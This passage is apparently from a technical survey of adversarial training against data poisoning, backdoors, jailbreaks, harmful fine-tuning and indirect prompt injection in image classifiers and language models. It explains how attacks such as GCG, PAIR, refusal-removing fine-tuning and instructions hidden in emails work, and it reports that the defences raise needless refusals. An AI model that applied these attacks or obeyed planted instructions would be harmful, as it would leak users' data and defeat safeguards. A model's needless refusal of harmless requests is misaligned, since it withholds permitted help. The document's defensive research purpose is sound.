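| Xu and colleagues | Noise-compensated SAM | 94.53 | 92.65 | 89.00 | 79.58 |
| Xu and colleagues | CTRR | 93.05 | 92.16 | 87.34 | 83.66 |
| *ASAM* | Ordinary | 91.32 | 87.68 | 82.50 | 68.35 |
| *ASAM* | SAM | 92.94 | 90.62 | 86.58 | 69.92 |
| Foret and colleagues | SAM | 95.1 | 93.4 | 90.5 | 77.9 |

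In Xu and colleagues' comparison, noise-compensated SAM beats SAM by a wide margin, but the original SAM results are better than those of the new method at every noise rate up to 60%. The training set-ups differ, and the two groups may have measured accuracy at different points in training. *ASAM* reports the highest accuracy reached, while Xu and colleagues show SAM's accuracy declining late in training. Their SAM baseline is also odd, since it does better with 80% wrong labels than with 60%. The correction probably prevents late memorisation, but it may add little to SAM with early stopping.

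Real annotation errors are rarely random, since people tend to mislabel images that are hard to recognise. When Xu and colleagues made 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong in a way that depended on the image, their method reached only about 70% accuracy, while the best method that selects samples or corrects labels reached 94.95%. On CIFAR-100, their method did better than that one, with about 65% against 59.40%. On Animals-10N, a dataset with real annotation errors, noise-compensated SAM raised accuracy from SAM's 81.96% to 84.32%, but the best label-cleaning method reached 87.10%. On Food-101N, the gain over SAM was only 0.4 points. SAM is therefore a sensible default when labels are unreliable, but identifying and correcting bad labels is usually better when a developer can do it.

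### Small changes to training inputs

An attacker can also poison a training set without changing the labels. They alter the images slightly, for example by adding faint patterns linked to the labels, and the network learns to rely on these patterns instead of the objects in the images. Checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack, because they are all correct.

Adversarial training is effective against such attacks. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tested six of them on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. With ordinary training, accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.62% to between 9.40% and 61.35%, depending on the attack. With PGD training, it stayed between 82.84% and 86.74%, about the same as the 85.18% reached with unaltered training data. Training on random noise of the same size was hardly better than ordinary training.

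#### Why adversarial training bounds the harm

The argument is short. Let $x$ be an original input and $\hat{x}$ the attacker's altered version. If the attacker changed it by at most $\varepsilon$, then $x$ also lies within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat{x}$. The search for the worst perturbation of $\hat{x}$ therefore covers the original input, so

$$L(\theta, x, y) \le \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, \hat{x}+\delta, y).$$

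The average adversarial loss on the altered data is therefore an upper bound on the average ordinary loss on the original data, so a developer who makes the adversarial loss small also makes the ordinary loss small.

The theorem holds for any classifier and any data distribution, provided that the attacker leaves the labels correct and the developer's budget is at least as large as the attacker's. It compares whole distributions, so a model trained on a finite dataset still has to generalise. The bound is useful only if adversarial training reaches a low loss, which becomes harder as the budget grows.

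In practice, the developer may do best with a smaller budget than the theorem requires. When the attacker had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the best budget for the developer was about 0.4 against two attacks, about 0.25 against two others and about 0.1 against a fifth attack. PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 9.4 points even if nobody has altered the data, so it makes sense only when the developer has a real reason to distrust the source.

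The shape of the region of perturbations allowed in adversarial training can matter more than its size. Tao and colleagues used images with a handwritten digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the other, where either half was enough to predict the label. An ordinary network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy fell to about 49%, roughly chance, when the researchers randomised the digits in the test images. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 across the whole image didn't help. When they instead allowed any change to the digit half and none to the photograph half during training, accuracy on the randomised images rose to between 88.6% and 91.2%. But this requires the developer to know where the misleading feature is.

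#### How altered data can undermine robustness

The theorem bounds the loss on clean inputs but not on attacked ones. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) found in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* that an attacker can raise the loss on attacked inputs by strengthening features that predict the label but that small perturbations can reverse.

The proof uses a simple model with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. One strong feature has an average of $y$, and $d$ weak features have an average of $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. Every feature has random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. With enough weak features, a classifier that uses all the features is very accurate on clean data, but an attacker who shifts every feature by $2\eta$ can reverse all the weak ones. The robust classifier uses only the strong feature. Adversarial training on the original data with a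 budget of $\varepsilon = 2\eta$ finds this classifier, because the worst perturbation removes the weak features' information about the label.

Suppose the attacker now shifts every feature in the training data by $\varepsilon$ towards the correct label. The weak features then have an average of $(\eta+\varepsilon)y$. The worst perturbation during training cancels this shift, leaving an average of $\eta y$, as in ordinary training on the original data. So adversarial training produces the fragile classifier. With $\eta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\sigma = 0.3$ and 30,000 weak features, the robust classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time under attack, and the fragile one less than 0.1%.

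This proof covers only linear classifiers, Gaussian data of this form and ℓ∞ perturbations. It also assumes that the attacker alters all the training data and that the developer uses the same budget as the attacker. The direction of the shift also matters, because shifting the features away from the correct label does no harm in this model, provided the shift is at least $\eta/2$ and less than 1/2.

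#### A larger budget as a remedy

In the Gaussian model, the developer needs a budget of $\varepsilon + \eta$ to cancel the strengthened features. For any data distribution, a budget of $2\varepsilon$ is enough, again assuming the labels are correct. This is because the altered training input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and an attack at test time moves the original by at most $\varepsilon$, so every attacked input lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the altered one.

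Tao and colleagues tested the attack and the remedy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The attacker altered every training image by up to 8/255, and the test attacks used the same budget:

| Training data | Method and budget | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PGD, 8/255 | 82.17 | 46.99 |
| Altered | PGD, 8/255 | 88.07 | 35.44 |
| Altered | PGD, 14/255 | 80.00 | 48.63 |
| Altered | TRADES, 12/255 | 79.63 | 47.83 |
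| Altered | MART, 14/255 | 77.29 | 47.67 |

The altered data raised clean accuracy by 5.9 points and lowered robust accuracy by 11.6, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would think the data were unusually good. PGD training with a budget of 14/255 restored the robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 8.1 points, to 2.2 points below its level with the original data and the usual budget. The altered data also raised clean accuracy on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack on those datasets by 5.6 to 15.1 points.

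The attack depends on controlling most of the dataset. When the attacker altered only 20% of the training images, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 50.56%, compared with 50.63% with none altered. With 60% altered, it was 46.98%. Tao and colleagues give the example of an organisation that alters all of its data before publishing it, so that competitors can't easily train a robust model. Someone who contributes a small part of a dataset collected from many sources would have much less effect.

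### Backdoors

Backdoors usually violate the conditions of these theorems. The attacker often changes labels as well as images, and a trigger such as a small, visible patch changes pixels by far more than the usual ℓ∞ budget allows. Tao and colleagues (2021) note that adversarial training has even strengthened backdoors in some experiments. This may be because adversarial training discourages the network from using faint features, so the network relies more on a conspicuous patch.

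Geiping and colleagues (2021) adapted adversarial training to poisoned data in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. They insert simulated poisons into the training batches so that the network learns to classify correctly despite them. They report that the defence also withstands attackers who know about it. As with any adversarial training, its protection depends on how closely the simulated attacks resemble the real one.

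Perturbing the weights can help repair a model after training. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found that backdoored models are unusually sensitive to worst-case perturbations of their neurons. When they perturbed the neurons, the models tended to predict the attacker's chosen label even on clean images. Their method removes the most sensitive neurons and needs clean data equal to only about 1% of the training set. Like adversarial weight perturbation, it searches for the most damaging weight changes, but it uses them to choose which neurons to remove.

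#### What independent tests found

Results for backdoor defences often don't carry over to other datasets or attacks. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

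Abad and colleagues then tested 16 defences in more than 3,000 experiments. The table gives some of the CIFAR-100 results, averaged over several attacks and network types. Attack success is how often an image with a trigger activates the backdoor.

| Defence | When it acts | Clean accuracy, no poison (%) | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned (%) | Attack success, 1% poisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | After training | 82.4 | 82.1 | 73.9 |
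| PDB | During training | 71.6 | 64.8 | 36.7 |
| NAD | After training | 68.3 | 64.5 | 33.2 |
| Trap and Replace | During training | 55.3 | 55.2 | 18.1 |
| I-BAU | After training | 39.6 | 40.2 | 24.6 |
| Metasift | Before training | 12.6 | 12.3 | 22.7 |

None of these defences achieves both high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate. I-BAU is the closest to adversarial training because it searches for a perturbation that fools the model on many images, then trains the model to resist it. It reduced attack success to about 25%, but clean accuracy was only about 40%, even when there was no backdoor to remove.

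The averages don't show how much the results differed between attacks. PDB and NAD cut the success rate of simple, localised triggers on CIFAR-100 to 1% or less, with 60% to 70% clean accuracy. They did much worse against Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels correct. Results also varied between datasets. Metasift made models nearly useless on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it was the only defence that worked, with about 71% clean accuracy and less than 1% attack success. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so some of the weak results may reflect poor tuning. But a developer who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor, or what its trigger looks like, can't easily tune a defence.

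Across ten runs with the same network and attack, attack success also fluctuated noticeably for more than half of the defences. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work next time.

#### Diluting a poison with clean data

Adding clean data to dilute the poison works against the altered images described above. Tao and colleagues found in 2021 that extra clean images improved accuracy with both ordinary and adversarial training. But adding clean data might strengthen a backdoor, because clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger could teach the model to show the poisoned behaviour only when the trigger is present.

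### Limiting the influence of each example

Another approach limits how much any single example can change the model, without guessing what the attacker did. In ordinary training, one extreme example can have an arbitrarily large gradient. With gradient clipping, the developer computes a separate gradient for each example and limits its size before averaging.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 examples and the developer clips every entry of each gradient to between −0.1 and 0.1. Replacing one example can change an entry of the sum by at most 0.2. Replacing ten can therefore change that entry of the average by at most

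$$\frac{2 \times 10 \times 0.1}{1000} = 0.002,$$

whatever the new examples contain. Clipping also weakens legitimate examples with large gradients, including rare or difficult ones, so a very low limit slows learning.

#### Adding noise

The limit applies to one update, but small effects can accumulate over thousands of updates. Differentially private training therefore also adds random noise to the clipped gradients, to make it hard to tell from the finished model whether any particular example was in the training set. If one example has little effect on the model, one poisoned example can't do much damage.

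The formal guarantee compares training on two datasets that differ in a single example. Apart from a small allowance, the probability of any outcome can differ by at most a factor of $e^c$, where a smaller $c$ means stronger privacy. Suppose that training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing some harmful behaviour, and that $c = 0.5$. Ignoring the allowance, changing one example can raise this chance to at most about 0.16%. Changing ten can raise it by a factor of up to $e^5$, to about 15%. With fourteen changed examples, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer gives any protection.

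Noise is therefore best suited to attacks that involve very few examples. A smaller $c$ protects against attacks that involve more examples but requires more noise, which makes it harder for the model to learn from legitimate data. Geiping and colleagues report that training with simulated poisons balanced protection and accuracy better than differentially private training.

#### Certificates for the training process

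Clipping also makes it possible to compute a guarantee for a particular model. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, apply interval bounds, which earlier tracked the possible values of each unit, to the weights during training:

1. At the start, each weight has one known value.
2. For every batch, the method computes the range of gradients that each example could produce, given the current ranges of the weights.
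3. It combines these ranges, allowing for the worst effect that up to $n$ poisoned examples could have.
4. It updates the range of each weight accordingly.

After training, the ranges contain every model that the attacker could have produced. If all these models give the same label to a test input, no allowed poisoning could have changed the prediction. The method covers small changes to inputs or labels, and also the replacement of whole examples. Replacements require clipping, because a single arbitrary example could otherwise make the ranges infinitely wide. The method usually adds less than twice the running time of standard training.

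The guarantee holds only if the attacker can't change the starting weights, the order of the data or settings such as the learning rate. The ranges can be very loose, because the method takes the worst case for each weight separately, even though no single set of poisoned examples could cause all the worst cases at once. Sosnin and colleagues measured this on a ten-weight model with 128 training examples and one flipped label. The interval method took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7, while an exact method took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15.3. The exact method is far too slow for large networks, so for now the developer has to narrow the ranges by using larger batches or training for fewer passes.

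Another approach splits the training data into many separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. A poisoned example can then affect only one model. If the winning label leads by 1,000 votes, the attacker has to change at least 500 models to overturn the result. For handwritten digits with flipped labels, this kind of voting always gave stronger guarantees than the interval method. However, it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while the interval method took a few seconds. The interval method did better than randomised smoothing only when few labels were flipped.

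Sosnin and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, adapting a classifier of retinal scans to a new disease by retraining only its final layer. Each batch contained 6,000 images, half of them showing the new disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original classifier's accuracy until about 600 images per batch, or 20% of the images of the new disease, could have wrong labels. A hospital can therefore use the method to work out how many labelling errors it can tolerate before retraining might reduce accuracy.

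Certifying a model against backdoors is harder, because the certificate must cover the trigger in the test image as well as the poisoned training data. On the retinal scans, allowing a change of 0.009 to each pixel at test time reduced the guaranteed accuracy to below 50%, even with no poisoned training data. At that level, the method can rule out only extremely faint triggers.

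## Perturbation training for language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, but an altered prompt, known as a jailbreak, can still get it to give a harmful answer. Adversarial training makes jailbreaks much less successful, and since 2024 it has been cheap enough for ordinary research budgets. However, the trained models often become less useful or refuse harmless requests.

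### Why the image method does not carry over directly

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly but can't make a similarly small change to a token. The gradient leads to points between tokens that don't correspond to any text, so the attacker has to try many candidates. Adding 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about $10^{90}$ possibilities.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much computation adversarial training takes. An earlier method, R2D2, trained models on hostile prompts found by GCG, an automated token search. Finding each prompt took 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, compared with 10 of each for a 10-step gradient search. One weight update on a batch took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with gradient search.

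Language models also differ from image classifiers in the error that training should prevent. An image classifier should keep the same label when its input changes slightly. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model's output should be safe whatever the prompt. A hostile prompt doesn't have to resemble the original request, so a small perturbation budget around that request covers only some of the possible attacks. The attacker also wants a particular kind of answer, so the search for a perturbation usually raises the probability of a harmful answer instead of just lowering that of the right one.

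Writing one token at a time adds a further difficulty because each token depends on those before it. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a standard refusal looks safe in ordinary tests, even if it can't correct itself after starting an unsafe answer.

### Perturbing the word embeddings

A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Embeddings can change by any amount, so projected gradient descent works on them as it does on pixels. Researchers first did this with text classifiers, and early studies reported that small perturbations improved both robustness and clean accuracy. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, found the familiar trade-off with larger perturbations. On a sentiment task with BERT, an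 older language model, larger attack steps raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, and training failed to converge when the steps were too large.

Xhonneux and colleagues adapted the idea to models that write text. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $\hat{y}$ a harmful answer, $y$ a refusal and $E(x)$ the embeddings of the request. The search finds the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely, with a separate limit for each token $i$:

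$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon} \log p_\theta\big(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta\big).$$

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*) + \log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful. For most models, the budget was between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding.

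The second term has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of the harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by 4.6, as much as raising the probability of a refusal from 1% to 100%. Training could therefore keep suppressing answers the model would almost never give. Xhonneux and colleagues guard against this by nearly switching off each term once it passes a threshold. A variant, CAPO, uses a loss that is lowest when the refusal's lead over the harmful answer is larger than in the original model by a fixed margin. This keeps the model close to its starting point, so CAPO does not need ordinary conversations in its training data.

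The experiments covered five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, succeeded 40% of the time against a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against one trained with CAT. None of the main attacks succeeded against the Phi-3-mini model trained with CAPO, although the tests used only 40 harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the same data without perturbations did not improve robustness. A single attack step gave about as much robustness as ten, unlike in image training, but reduced usefulness slightly more.

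#### Why embeddings protect against real prompts

No user can type a perturbed embedding, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help against text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, analysed a much simpler system, a one-layer linear transformer that solves regression problems. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples and a new question. In training, the attacker shifts the embeddings of the examples by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, the attacker shifts the last $M$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix $W$, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, the error under attack is at most

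$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1).$$

A larger budget for the embeddings makes the first term smaller. With $\sigma_{\min} = 1$ and the other quantities fixed, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 halves the term, and raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 2 divides the term by 17. This links robustness in one space to robustness in the other, but only for a linear model trained on a simplified upper bound of its loss. The second term doesn't shrink, and training can also change the singular values. The bound also gives no reason to stop increasing $\varepsilon$, but the experiments of Xhonneux and colleagues show that larger perturbations make real models less useful.

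The formula also suggests avoiding both very large and very small singular values. Fu and Wang therefore penalize the spread of the singular values by adding the term $\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar{\sigma})^2$, where $\bar{\sigma}$ is their average.

#### Attack success and usefulness in six models

Fu and Wang tested both versions on 100 harmful requests. They measured usefulness by how often a judging model preferred the answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, after allowing for length. Each cell gives the percentage for the original model, after CAT, and after CAT with the extra penalty:

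| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
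| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

CAT made both attacks less successful on every model, but average usefulness fell from 82.6% to 47.4%. Mistral won nine in ten comparisons before CAT and fewer than two in ten after it.

The evidence is mixed for Fu and Wang's conclusion that the penalty improves the trade-off. Usefulness rose sharply for Vicuna and Mistral but fell for the other four models, by a further 16 points in the case of Llama 3.1. The two versions also differ in the weight given to the safety loss, which Fu and Wang set to 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in their own version. The lower weight could by itself explain why Vicuna and Mistral kept more of their usefulness. When they varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1, neither usefulness nor robustness changed in a consistent direction, which also makes it doubtful that the penalty caused the gains.

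#### Requests that the training set missed

Continuous training searches thoroughly around each request in its dataset, but these datasets are small. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues note that trained models still fail on simple rewordings and translations of requests they otherwise refuse. They distinguish two sources of error. Training can fail to find the worst perturbation of a known request, or the dataset can include too few kinds of request. Earlier work concentrated on the first.

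Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), also addresses the second. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to generate varied requests that fit a known harmful answer. The developer then perturbs the embeddings of these requests as in CAT. The training set had 1,600 generated requests, 16 for each of 100 harmful behaviours. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues also prove that the average loss under attack differs between generated and real requests by at most $2B\eta$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\eta$ is the distance between the two distributions. For $\eta = 0.1$, this bound is still a fifth of $B$, and nobody can measure $\eta$ for natural language.

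*MixAT* (2025) broadens the training by combining embedding perturbations with some text attacks. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), MixAT training takes about as long as CAT.

### Perturbing the internal activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's hidden activations rather than its input embeddings. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, argue that fine-tuning often suppresses a harmful capability without removing it. Activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so perturbing them might bring the capability back and let training act on it directly.

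Write the model as $g_\theta(f_\theta(x))$, where $f_\theta$ computes the activations at some layer and $g_\theta$ does the rest. The objective has the same form as for embeddings:

$$\min_\theta\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big), \qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\hat{y}\big).$$

The search for a perturbation lowers the loss on the harmful answer $\hat{y}$, and the weight update then lowers the loss on the refusal $y$ with the perturbation in place. In earlier latent training, the search had no target answer and only raised the loss on the refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this untargeted method did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others. They perturb only the prompt's activations, and they got better results from perturbing four evenly spaced layers than from perturbing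 one.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, give a complete configuration:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Where the perturbations go | The embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 |
| Budget | ℓ2 radius of 6 |
| Search | 16 steps of projected gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 |
| Weight updates per search | 4, learning rate 0.00008 |
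| Length of training | 500 steps |
| Weights trained | A low-rank adapter (small matrices added to the frozen model), rank 64 |

Each search is used for four weight updates. Excluding any training on ordinary data, four updates take 20 forward and backward passes, or five per update, compared with eleven per update in ten-step PGD training on images.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with perturbations of both embeddings and activations. Six kinds of attack succeeded, on average, 19.6% of the time against the original model, 6.0% after ordinary refusal training and 1.8% after training with perturbations. The most successful attack worked 48.8%, 13.5% and 6.8% of the time, respectively. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. On Llama 2, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure,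 with over 700 times fewer passes.

They also report removing backdoors without knowing the trigger, whereas earlier work had found that ordinary adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor in a language model.

#### Perturbations without a target

A search that always aims at the same harmful answer may find much the same failure each time. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) removes the target and searches for many different failures at once. The method adds one of $K$ directions, $v_1,\dots,v_K$, at a time to the activations at an early layer and measures the change at a later layer, where the model's choice between answering and refusing forms. For each direction, it averages this change over a batch of harmful requests to get a vector $c_k$. The search then maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix $C =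 [c_1,\dots,c_K]$.

The nuclear norm rewards changes that are large and different from one another. If two changes of length 1 point the same way, the norm is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If they are at right angles, the norm is 2. Each change also has to be similar across requests, or the average $c_k$ will be small. After the search, the model learns to refuse harmful requests under every direction found. On harmless requests, a KL penalty keeps its predictions close to those of the original model.

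Chen and colleagues tested three models against seven attacks. The table gives the average harmfulness score of the answers, from 0 to 100, and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused. General accuracy is the average percentage on three standard tests:

| Model | Training | Harmfulness | Needless refusal | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 29.4 | 5.6 | 79.4 |
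| Qwen2.5 7B | Targeted latent | 10.2 | 21.5 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DAT | 8.7 | 15.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Target-free latent | 4.1 | 12.5 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 15.7 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Targeted latent | 6.6 | 38.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAT | 6.3 | 27.4 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Target-free latent | 4.2 | 19.5 | 63.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 50.8 | 1.2 | 58.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Targeted latent | 12.7 | 4.7 | 56.8 |
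| Mistral 7B | DAT | 10.9 | 3.3 | 57.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Target-free latent | 5.3 | 4.2 | 57.3 |

Target-free training has the lowest average harmfulness on all three models. Much of its lead comes from one attack that disguises requests as code, where the older methods hardly helped. On Qwen, for example, the score for that attack fell from 23.3 to 19.9 with targeted training and to 6.3 with target-free training. ReFAT and Deep-Refusal, two older latent methods, fell between the targeted and target-free methods on Qwen.

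An ablation supports the emphasis on variety. Training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than training with a single targeted direction. However, all the perturbations are fixed vectors that the attacker adds to the activations, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these cover only activations close to the model's normal ones.

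Every method at least roughly doubled needless refusals on every model, but these results are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues' training data include 1,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench, the benchmark they use to measure needless refusal. They kept these separate from the test requests, but training on them probably helps their method on this test.

#### What ordinary data preserve

Sheshadri and colleagues measured almost no needless refusal on Llama 3, while Chen and colleagues measured 38.4% for targeted latent training on the same model. The results probably differ because Sheshadri and colleagues used harmless requests worded like harmful ones, while Chen and colleagues used OR-Bench, whose requests touch on sensitive subjects.

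In July 2026, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues reported a more extreme case in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. Standard latent training uses 4,947 harmful requests and relies on fine-tuning with 165,297 ordinary ones to preserve the model's general abilities. On Qwen3 8B, they stopped this training before scores on general tests began to fall. The original model refused 53% of 1,000 difficult but harmless OR-Bench requests, and the trained one refused 99%. The ordinary requests evidently protected the test scores but did not teach the model to tell harmful requests from merely sensitive ones.

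Their alternative uses no harmful requests at all. It trains on 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and the model has to disagree with each one while a latent perturbation pushes it to agree. After 30 steps, attack success was near zero on most of the six tests, general scores had barely changed and needless refusal was 66%. The method also worked on Mistral 7B without any retuning:

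| Attack on Mistral 7B | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 79 | 33 |
| GCG | 78 | 3 |
| PAIR | 73 | 25 |
| TAP (also rewrites requests) | 68 | 17 |

It is less clear that personality contributes much to the drop in attack success. Attack success also eventually fell when Merzouk and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the model learned to agree with the bad statements and disagree with the good ones, and when they shuffled the labels or used irrelevant traits. These versions badly damaged the model's general abilities, which suggests that disrupting a model can be enough to lower the attack success rate. Relevant statements with correct labels seem to matter mainly for limiting the damage. Merzouk and colleagues did not design an attack specifically against their method, and they tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

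A developer can also leave the weights alone and adjust the activations while the model is in use. Assogba and colleagues do this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features. Their method made Llama 3.1 8B about as safe as latent training did and left it markedly more useful. Latent training made three other models safer than their method did, but its balance between safety and usefulness was fixed once training ended.

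### Resisting later harmful fine-tuning

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can try to train away its refusals, either on downloaded weights or through a company's fine-tuning service. Perturbations during safety training can simulate such fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues added latent perturbations to methods that remove dangerous knowledge, and the resulting models needed substantially more examples to relearn it.

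*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) reports that harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations a model produces for its safety-training prompts. During safety training, the method adds the worst small perturbation to the activations at each layer and trains the model to refuse despite it. This resembles latent adversarial training, but the perturbation simulates the effect of a future change in the weights rather than a hostile prompt.

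*Booster* (2024), from the same research group, simulates the fine-tuning more directly. Let $f(\theta)$ be the loss on refusals and $h(\theta)$ the loss on harmful answers. The method minimises

$$f(\theta)+\lambda\left[h(\theta)-h\!\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\right)\right].$$

The bracket measures how much one step of harmful fine-tuning would lower the harmful loss. For a small step, it is about $\alpha\|\nabla h(\theta)\|$, so Booster looks for weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat. Sharpness-aware minimisation also penalises the length of a gradient, but it uses the gradient of the ordinary loss. The two methods have a similar weakness, because flatness at the starting point is weak evidence of the slope after hundreds of steps.

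Tamper-resistant training therefore simulates longer attacks. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps, measures how well the attack worked, and updates the original weights to make the attack less effective. A separate loss preserves the model's ordinary abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, reported that the trained models resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps.

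Later tests were less favourable. *Antidote* (2024), by several of the *Vaccine* researchers, found that longer or more aggressive fine-tuning could defeat defences applied during safety training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Qi, Wei and colleagues, found that small changes to the fine-tuning set-up could undo tamper-resistant training. These methods can make misuse slower and more expensive, but a developer who releases a model's weights should assume that a determined user can remove its refusals.

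### Instructions hidden in documents

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in emails or web pages that an assistant may read. If the assistant follows them, it might send private data to the attacker while the user thinks it is summarising a message. Because the user's own request is legitimate, the assistant should complete it and ignore the hidden instructions rather than refuse.

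Google trained Gemini 2.5 for this by fine-tuning it on successful attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes three steps:

1. Create varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and has access to private information.
2. Use automated attacks to insert hidden instructions that make the model misbehave.
3. Generate safe answers to the same conversations with the help of a warning in the prompt, and keep only those that carry out the user's request.

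Google combined this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and needs no prepared answers. It then ran new attacks against the finished model, without any outside filters. The email tool had appeared in the training data, but the calendar tool had not:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 (%) | Email, Gemini 2.5 (%) | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 (%) | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
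| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

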